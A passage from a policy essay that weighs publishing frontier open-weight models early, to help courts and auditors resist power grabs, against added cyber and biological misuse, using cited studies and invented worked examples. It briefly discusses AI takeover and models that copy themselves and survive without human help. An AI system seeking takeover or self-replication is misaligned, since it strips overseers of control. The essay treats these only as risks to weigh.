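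The NCSC sounded more worried on 1 December, after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, which had no planted flaw to find. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the agency called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and wanted organisations to install patches within hours. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* attributes the change in risk to progress in frontier models. If open models continue to trail by four to seven months in hacking, one could pass the same test between April and July 2027. Early release would give criminals that ability now, before most organisations had acted on the NCSC's advice.

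### Biological attacks

A deliberately caused epidemic could do far more harm than hacked browsers, but there have been so few bioterrorist attacks that we can learn little from them about how much AI would help attackers. Scott Alexander notes in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the non-state attacks in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents have a median death toll of zero. Most agents terrorists have traditionally used, such as anthrax and ricin, are also hard to use on a large scale.

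Özcan and colleagues describe a broad consensus, set out in the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, that future models would probably give significant help to motivated people with average expertise, including in creating new pathogens. As of July 2025, they had not seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but they warned against treating this as proof of safety.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it for biological and cyber misuse, because anyone could do the same after release, and compared the result with other open and closed models. It concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than what people already had. This is a better test than checking whether the released model refuses a request. But OpenAI was judging its own product without outside oversight, and gpt-oss was weaker than the best closed models, so the result is poor evidence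 about the danger of releasing a frontier model.

Someone who gets good advice from a model still needs materials and a laboratory. Özcan and colleagues suggest stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help no matter which model a terrorist had used. Davidson expects AI to help develop biological defences. Both the screening and the defences take time to build, and early release would leave less time to do it.

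### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer that wants to publish weights can filter the training data to try to keep the model from learning the most dangerous skills. According to Tse and colleagues, recent studies found that models trained on filtered data resist harmful retraining much better than models made safe after training, and do just as well on unrelated tasks. Methods for making a trained model forget something often only hide the knowledge, and researchers have recovered it by retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

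Moonshot filtered material about cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain the new model would otherwise have made. AISI still rated the published model comparable to Mythos 5 in hacking.

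The effect may be small partly because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, which had already learned whatever its original data contained. Another reason is probably that hacking depends on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Biology may suit filtering better, because a developer can leave out detailed material on dangerous pathogens without making the model worse at law or accounting. But Tse and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities, and a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it later.

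Most institutions that check power would lose very little from filtering. A court needs a model that can read and draft, and an auditor needs one that can follow money, but neither needs help with viruses. A newspaper that wanted to look for flaws in its own network would lose some useful help, but it could get a hacking model through guaranteed access. If developers could reliably separate these skills, they could publish near-frontier models that do most of the work defenders need in a power grab and withhold the dangerous skills. Some researchers are trying to put selected skills into parts of a model that the developer can leave out at release, though so far only on a small scale.

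Tse and colleagues' framework covers all the decisions around such a release. Concordia AI, an AI safety group, developed it with Z.ai. It adapts an existing risk process for frontier models, in six stages, to developers who lose control of the model once they publish it.

| Stage | What it requires for open weights |
|---|---|
| Identification | List the ways people could misuse the model, or weaken its safeguards by accident |
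| Thresholds | Treat a capability as dangerous at a lower level than in a closed model |
| Analysis | Retrain and attack the model as a capable criminal would, then compare it with what is already available |
| Evaluation | Decide whether to publish fully, restrict or stage the release, or suspend it |
| Mitigation | Filter training data and strengthen safeguards before release |
| Governance | Give hosts and companies that modify the model responsibilities of their own |

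Under the framework, an open model needs the most testing if it would exceed the closed frontier, standard tests if it would match the frontier, and much less if it would fall well behind. Releasing a model early therefore requires more testing than releasing it later, and that testing takes up some of the months that early release is meant to save.

Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. But Axios reported that Z.ai planned to delay releasing the weights by only two weeks. Glasswing's first partners had up to seven months. Ament and colleagues built their exploits after Z.ai had finished its safety work, so two weeks was not enough to make the model safe to publish.

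### Would small disasters come first?

Alexander is willing to wait for a first small disaster because he expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times as effective. A campaign of anthrax letters might then kill two people instead of one, and he predicts that the government would "go into panic mode and ban everything". With hacking, he expects billions of dollars in damage to provoke the same reaction long before the internet collapses. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but readily overreacts to them, as it did after 9/11.

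He thinks the strongest argument against his view is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that the threat may go from mild to catastrophic before anyone attempts an attack. He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would get people's attention.

A rough calculation with invented inputs shows how much depends on how fast AI improves. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If each doubling takes five months, the interval lasts almost four years. If somebody makes a serious attempt once every five years on average, the chance of at least one attempt during that interval is 53%. If AI improves twice as fast, the chance falls to 31%. If AI also triples the frequency of attempts, the chance rises to 68%. For the warning to be reliable, attempts would have to become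 much more common.

Investigators would also have to realise that AI had helped. A company may have logs if a terrorist used its service, but if the terrorist downloaded a model, the only record may be on their own computer. And a ban would only stop later releases. If it came eight months after the release of the model used in the attack, the next attacker could still get every open model published in those eight months.

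Hacking may alarm governments less than Alexander expects. The NCSC responded to the autumn's attacks with security advice, which may have been right for attacks that good practice could stop, but was far from a panic. His argument is still more convincing for hacking than for biology, because frequent attacks of many sizes give a government several chances to react.

Davidson told AXRP that AI-enabled coups were probably the second most important risk from AI, after AI systems taking control, and more important than AI-assisted bioterrorism or cyberattacks. Since few people were working on coups, he thought extra effort there might do more good than on any of the other risks. He said he had not thought in depth about the comparison with terrorism.

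His main reason was that many people want more power, and some of them will control advanced AI by default, while very few people want to kill everyone and almost everybody with power wants to prevent it. He also found it easier to see how a coup could have permanent effects, since whoever seized control could keep it, whereas a biological weapon would be unlikely to cause extinction.

Davidson's ranking of coups above bioterrorism supports early release less than it seems to. He worried less about bioterrorism partly because developers test for the danger, so for the risk to materialize, society would have to make models very widely available despite evidence that they were dangerous. Publishing a frontier model's weights could make such a model available in this way. Someone can agree with him that coups are the bigger problem today and still expect early release to make misuse a much bigger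 problem than it is now.

### If someone else would publish anyway

A developer can answer all this by saying that a rival will soon publish an equally capable model. Tse and colleagues call the extra danger from a release its marginal risk, and agree that it is small if people can already get the same capability cheaply elsewhere. This was roughly OpenAI's reason for releasing gpt-oss. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable safety evaluations. Withholding gpt-oss would therefore have delayed terrorists seeking such a model by only a few weeks.

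The argument is much weaker for a model at the frontier, since no open model is as good yet. If open developers would match it in four to ten months, publishing the frontier model adds the misuse during those months. That could be a lot if maintainers are still fixing the flaws the model can find, or very little if its advantage over open models is mostly in law. A rival could also study the published weights and catch up with the next model sooner, which would prolong the extra misuse.

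If a rival plans to publish a similar model soon, early release adds less harm, but it also adds less benefit, because a court gains only the months before the rival publishes. Supporters of early release need to use the same assumption about rivals when estimating both, and to show that those months matter more to institutions resisting a power grab than to criminals.

Marginal risks can also add up. Suppose each new open model raises the danger by 10% compared with models already public. Every developer can honestly call its own release a small change, but after seven releases the danger has almost doubled. Tse and colleagues recommend checking the total risk regularly, as well as the risk of each release. No single developer is responsible for the total, so a government or an independent body probably has to check it.

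Gomes argues that restricting open weights may just move misuse to places where nobody can see it. As evidence that people evade restrictions, he cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips and a survey in which 69% of security leaders knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. This evidence works better against banning models that are already public than against delaying new ones, because an employee who uses a forbidden chatbot has found an easy substitute, while a criminal who wants an unpublished frontier model has to steal it or wait.

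### When a disaster makes a power grab easier

Misuse also matters to people who care only about power grabs, because a disaster could leave fewer people in control of AI. Özcan and colleagues warn that one case of misuse "could end openness altogether". After an attack that killed thousands of people, a government might ban new open-weight models and decide who could use the strongest closed ones. If it also merged the leading companies' projects for security reasons, a few officials could gain exclusive access to the strongest models. Even if they acted in good faith, a later president would inherit the arrangement.

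The US government has already begun limiting access to AI models, even without a disaster. It issued the June order against Fable 5, and the White House helps choose who gets early access to new models. The government would probably tighten those limits after an attack, when few legislators would want to defend wider access.

A disaster wouldn't have to lead to centralisation, because a government could respond by requiring safety tests, screening DNA orders or making hosts check their customers, and still allow several companies to compete. Even a ban on new releases would leave institutions with models they already downloaded, though these would gradually become outdated.

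Some technical responses to misuse would also create new ways to cut institutions off from AI. Gomes proposes chips that can verify what software they are running, overseen by an international body with some of the International Atomic Energy Agency's functions for nuclear technology. This might limit misuse without banning open models. But if one government controlled the approvals, it could shut down a court's own server, so control over approvals would have to be divided, as with escrow keys.

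Open models that arrive several months later also reach criminals, so they too can lead to a disaster through misuse and a public backlash. Early release makes it more likely that the disaster comes before defences are ready, and that the public blames the decision to publish. The backlash could then lead to the exclusive access that early release was meant to prevent.

A legislature could reduce this danger by requiring in advance that any emergency restriction on AI leave the courts, the opposition and independent auditors with models as capable as the executive's. Such a law would be much easier to pass while nobody was frightened and no president had yet asked for an exception.

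## Comparing the policies under stated assumptions

A developer with a new frontier model can leave institutions to wait for open models to catch up, or give them the model earlier in one of three ways. It can guarantee access to named institutions, publish the weights at launch, or give defenders access first and publish the weights later. Project Glasswing resembled the first stage of the third policy, but Anthropic never published the weights.

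### A break-even rule

Early release is worth it if

*fall in the chance of a successful power grab × harm of a successful power grab > added misuse harm*

Suppose early release lowers the chance of a successful power grab from 1% to 0.7% but adds 20,000 deaths from misuse. The two policies are then equally good if a successful power grab is as bad as about 6.7 million deaths.

The reduction in the chance of a power grab from giving defenders early access includes only power grabs that the extra months would stop. It excludes coups that end before anyone can use the model and gradual power grabs that leave time for open models to arrive anyway.

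If open models will reach the same level in *L* months, publishing one model early only brings forward its protection and its misuse by *L* months. Say it lowers the chance of a successful power grab by *g* and adds misuse harm *m* in each of those months, and a power grab does harm *H*. Early release is then worth it if

*L × g × H > L × m*

The lag *L* cancels, so a longer lag makes the choice matter more but doesn't change which policy is better unless it also changes *g* or *m*. It probably changes both, because a longer lag usually means a bigger gap in capability. Early misuse may also be worse than the same misuse six months later, since defences are weakest just after a new capability appears.

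A policy of publishing every model at launch keeps the best public weights *L* months newer than they would otherwise be. If the lag is six months (*L* = 6), releasing one model early adds six months of protection and misuse, while following the policy for ten years adds ten years of both. A developer that publishes one model and sees no disaster has therefore learned little about the policy.

### A worked example

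All the numbers in this example are invented. It covers one year of a standing policy in one country, with a catch-up lag of six months. If institutions wait for open models, the chance of a successful power grab is 1% a year, and a successful one is as bad as 10 million deaths.

Publishing the weights at launch lowers that chance by 0.30 percentage points and adds 20,000 expected deaths a year from misuse. Guaranteed access starts earlier, when the developer's own staff get the model, so it lowers the chance by 0.40 points if the access survives the power grab. If someone cuts it off, the institutions have to use trailing open models and gain nothing. The access survives three times in four, so the average reduction is 0.30 points. Theft and abuse by recipients add 1,000 deaths.

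Under the defenders-first policy, institutions get the same guaranteed access, and the developer publishes the weights three months after launch. If someone cuts off access, the published weights still lower the chance by 0.15 points. The public gets each model three months early instead of six, so publication adds 10,000 deaths. Theft and abuse add the same 1,000 as before.

| Policy | Fall in yearly chance (points) | Harm avoided (deaths) | Added misuse (deaths) | Net gain |
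|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wait for open models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guaranteed access | 0.30 | 30,000 | 1,000 | 29,000 |
| Release weights at launch | 0.30 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Defenders first, then release | 0.34 | 33,750 | 11,000 | 22,750 |

Guaranteed access comes out best because it gives as much protection as publication with much less misuse. All three forms of prepositioning beat waiting.

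Nobody can measure the 1%. Davidson told AXRP that he would put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a number he called "very made up". He assumed two uncertain steps, each with a probability of about 40%, then wondered whether the estimate should be higher because either a company or a president could attempt a coup. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson*, he gave the same 10% for the next 30 years, compared with about 2% from political trends without AI. Spread evenly, 10% over 30 years is about 0.35% a year. But he also expects the risk to appear and be settled within a four-year period, and 10% over four years is about 2.6% a year. Early release could therefore be worth about seven times as much in those years as it would be at the 30-year average risk.

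### What changes the ranking

The table below gives the net gain over waiting when one assumption changes.

| Change | Guaranteed access | Release at launch | Defenders first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 29,000 | 10,000 | 22,750 |
| Faster progress doubles both protection and misuse | 58,000 | 20,000 | 45,500 |
| Progress is too fast for institutions to prepare | −1,000 | −20,000 | −11,000 |
| Access survives one power grab in ten | 3,000 | 10,000 | 6,500 |
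| Misuse is five times as deadly | 25,000 | −70,000 | −21,250 |
| Misuse is a tenth as deadly | 29,900 | 28,000 | 32,650 |
| A power grab is ten times as bad | 299,000 | 280,000 | 326,500 |

Faster progress is a realistic possibility. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. If faster progress makes a six-month lag matter twice as much to both judges and criminals, the ranking of the policies stays the same. Release at launch ranks below waiting only if misuse grows more than one and a half times as much as protection. In the extreme case, a usurper could finish taking power before any institution had the model working. No policy would then provide any protection, but the misuse would remain, so waiting would be best.

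The choice among the three forms of prepositioning depends most on how trustworthy whoever grants access is. In the example, guaranteed access is best if it would survive more than a third of power grabs. If it would survive between about a quarter and a third, defenders-first is best, and if it would survive fewer, release at launch is best. This share shouldn't be estimated from ordinary reliability. A service that works on 99% of ordinary days could still fail in most power grabs, because a usurper has a reason to cut it off.

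The calculation also overstates the value of defenders-first when trust is low, because it assumes the developer will keep its promise to publish the weights. A company willing to cut off a court's access might also break that promise. Placing the weights in escrow with an automatic release date would make the promise harder to break.

Publication suffers most if it helps biological attackers more than assumed. If misuse deaths rise fivefold, release at launch and defenders-first both become worse than waiting, while guaranteed access loses little. Defenders-first becomes the best policy if publication at launch would add fewer than about 7,500 deaths a year. Lower misuse alone never makes release at launch the best policy, as long as guaranteed access has a 75% chance of surviving.

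Assuming a worse power grab also favours defenders-first, because the published weights are a backup if guaranteed access fails. In the example, the severity of a power grab is a stronger argument for having two independent ways to get the model than for publishing immediately, although people who think a power grab would be permanent often take that as a reason to publish immediately.

### How much a head start helps

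Two recent models of release decisions examine defenders-first policies more carefully, though both deal with attackers in general and neither includes a power grab. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares controlled access, a defenders-first period followed by publication, publication with safeguards, and publication with minimal restrictions. Defenders and attackers each take a random time to get ready, and the head start works only if the defender is ready before the attacker finds an equally good model elsewhere and before the developer publishes. The chance of this is

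*μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))*

where *μ* is the rate at which defenders get ready, *λ* is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *τ* is the length of the head start in years.

Suppose a court needs three months on average to put a model to use, and criminals need six months on average to get a comparable one. With a three-month head start, the court is ready first 52% of the time. Doubling the head start raises this to 63%, and even an unlimited head start raises it only to 67%. Halving the court's preparation time while keeping the three-month head start raises it to 73%. Funding engineers to speed up the court's preparation may therefore help more than delaying publication longer.

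Commey also points out that withholding a model doesn't disarm an adversary who already has an adequate substitute. For the same reason, keeping the weights private doesn't weaken a president or chief executive with early access, so the policy's benefit has to come from what it denies to criminals.

Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publication with safeguards was best in 44%, defenders-first in 31% and controlled access in 18%. Commey warns that these shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Over a wider range, controlled access was best in 32% of combinations and publication with safeguards in 33%. As in the worked example, the amount of misuse had a large effect. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38% of those with the most.

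*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) modelled a contest over software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit. When both sides got the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left the defender hardly better off. Giving Mythos to the defender alone lowered the frequency to 0.26. For the Mythos release, the best head start was about 168 days, somewhat less than the seven months Glasswing's first partners may have had. The 168-day figure is rough, because the success rates came from a panel of five simulated security experts, all running on GPT-5.1.

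Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two sides matters more than their shared level. In a power grab, a head start usually can't put defenders ahead, because the executive or the company has the model too, so a court can normally be level with them at best. The result gives much stronger support for giving defenders early access to protect their networks than for any particular delay for legal or political work.

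A head start for defenders also helps less in biology. In its July statement on open weights, Anthropic worried that a capable model might help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Three months, which is long enough to patch a browser, is far too short to stockpile a vaccine.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a similar comparison in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (June 2025). He estimates that open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if only well-guarded closed models had this ability. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million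 people.

He puts the added chance of such a pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the total requires a chance nearer 0.3% or some much deadlier pandemics. He says the estimate is quite uncertain and depends heavily on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are. In the comments on the post, one reader thought 0.1% was too low, and another doubted that terrorists try to maximise deaths.

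Greenblatt thinks the benefits are probably even larger. Researchers outside the companies can retrain open models and study their internals, which helps them learn how to keep AI under control. Open models also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of AI takeover at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction could save more people than the misuse kills. Without these effects on later risks, he would consider the releases harmful. He calls the deaths "a large tax in blood" and advises people who worry most about AI takeover not to campaign for or against such releases.

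He mentions power grabs only briefly, as one of the risks that public awareness might reduce. He doesn't count the help an open model could give a court or a newspaper, so someone who expects that help to be large has a further reason to favour release. But he says the benefits of release would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Guaranteed access for courts, if it worked, would weaken the case for release in the same way.

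His estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year also compares having such open models with having none. If another developer would publish an equal model six months later, releasing one early adds about 50,000 expected deaths. His later comment on gpt-oss, *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*, gives a much smaller figure of about 2,000, and he tentatively supported the release. The model added little to what terrorists could already get. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI found gpt-oss only 1.2 percentage points behind its best closed model on a biology test, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed comparably.

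Later evidence makes Greenblatt's concern about biology look reasonable. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That increase of 1.2 percentage points would match Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 expected deaths a year if these epidemics killed about 8 million people on average.

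In April 2026, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, found that an early version of GPT-5.5 scored higher than every human expert on tests of biological knowledge. Its results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive. Safeguards outside the models have made less progress. Greenblatt thought that better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the danger at the level he was considering. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports the first serious bipartisan bill in the United States to require such screening, but the bill is not yet law.

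Greenblatt also expected open weights to become harmful once models could make algorithmic progress about 1.5 times faster, copy themselves and survive without human help, or greatly speed up research on biological weapons. In April 2026, he estimated in *My picture of the present in AI* that AI was making research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times faster. This doesn't mean his threshold had been crossed, because AI progress also needs other inputs, especially computing power, as Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Models have improved a lot since then, although Google DeepMind still reported no significant speed-up in October. So Greenblatt's 2025 conclusion only weakly supports publishing the best models of December 2026, which may be close to the point where he would oppose publication.

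### Why irreversibility does not settle the matter

Opponents of early release often argue that waiting keeps more options open, because a developer can publish weights later but cannot take them back once they are published. That is a good argument if nothing irreversible can happen during the wait. But Forethought warns that the leaders of an AI-enabled coup might stay in power indefinitely, with AI systems carrying out their goals far into the future. Those leaders could also forbid the delayed release.

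Supporters of early release can make the same mistake by treating a power grab as permanent and misuse as a passing problem. Deaths in a pandemic are permanent too, and some power grabs fail within hours or collapse after a few years. Permanence makes an outcome worse, so it belongs in the estimate of harm on both sides of the break-even rule. The likelihood of the outcome, and how much a release would change it, have to be estimated separately.

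If open models will catch up in six months, weights with the same ability will then be public and impossible to withdraw, whatever the developer does. Publishing now irreversibly adds six months of access, along with any deaths or protection that result. The argument for caution is much stronger for an ability that no open developer would otherwise publish, because early release then adds misuse until there are defences against it.

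Waiting also helps only if people use the time to learn or build something. For example, three months of testing might show that a model can help amateurs make a virus, and the developer could then keep its weights closed. If nobody plans to run the tests or fix the flaws, waiting mainly postpones the choice.

A developer can withdraw guaranteed access from people who misuse it, but a president can exploit that same ability, so reversibility isn't always an advantage either.

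### What the calculation leaves out

The example treats power grabs and misuse as separate risks, although a disaster caused by misuse could make a power grab easier. The fall of 0.30 points should be net of this effect, but nobody knows how large the effect is.

AI systems might also seize power for themselves. In the discussion of Forethought's report, one reader argued that a human takeover could be a good outcome if it was only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and prevented one. Another replied that someone attempting a coup would probably make an AI takeover more likely, by deploying AI without proper safeguards and following plans they didn't fully understand. The reply seems more convincing, but it doesn't support every form of prepositioning equally. Independent audits should reduce the risk of both human and AI takeovers, whereas publishing weights might help outside developers build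 more dangerous systems sooner.

The calculation counts power grabs in only one country, while misuse deaths could occur anywhere. Published weights could also protect courts and opposition groups in many countries, including some where no American company would guarantee them access. Davidson told AXRP there was a very large risk that leaders of already autocratic countries, such as China and Russia, would use AI to entrench their power. Counting these countries would raise the estimated value of publishing the weights, though institutions that have already lost their independence may be unable to use the model.

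The comparison also leaves out ordinary benefits. Tse and colleagues list transparency, research, wider adoption and a broader spread of power among the benefits of open weights, and note that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these may outweigh the added risk. The report itself says this about models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous, and adds that it depends on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. In Commey's calculations, the size of such everyday benefits changed the ranking at least as much as how quickly adversaries found substitutes.

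The hardest problem is deciding how many deaths to treat as equivalent to losing a democracy. Ten million is a placeholder, and two people who agree on every fact could choose numbers that differ by a factor of a hundred. They could avoid the conversion by reporting the two effects separately. In the example, release at launch adds 20,000 expected deaths a year and lowers the yearly chance of losing self-government by 0.30 percentage points. But most of those expected deaths might come from a single pandemic that probably won't happen, and people in countries that had no say in the release would bear much of the risk.
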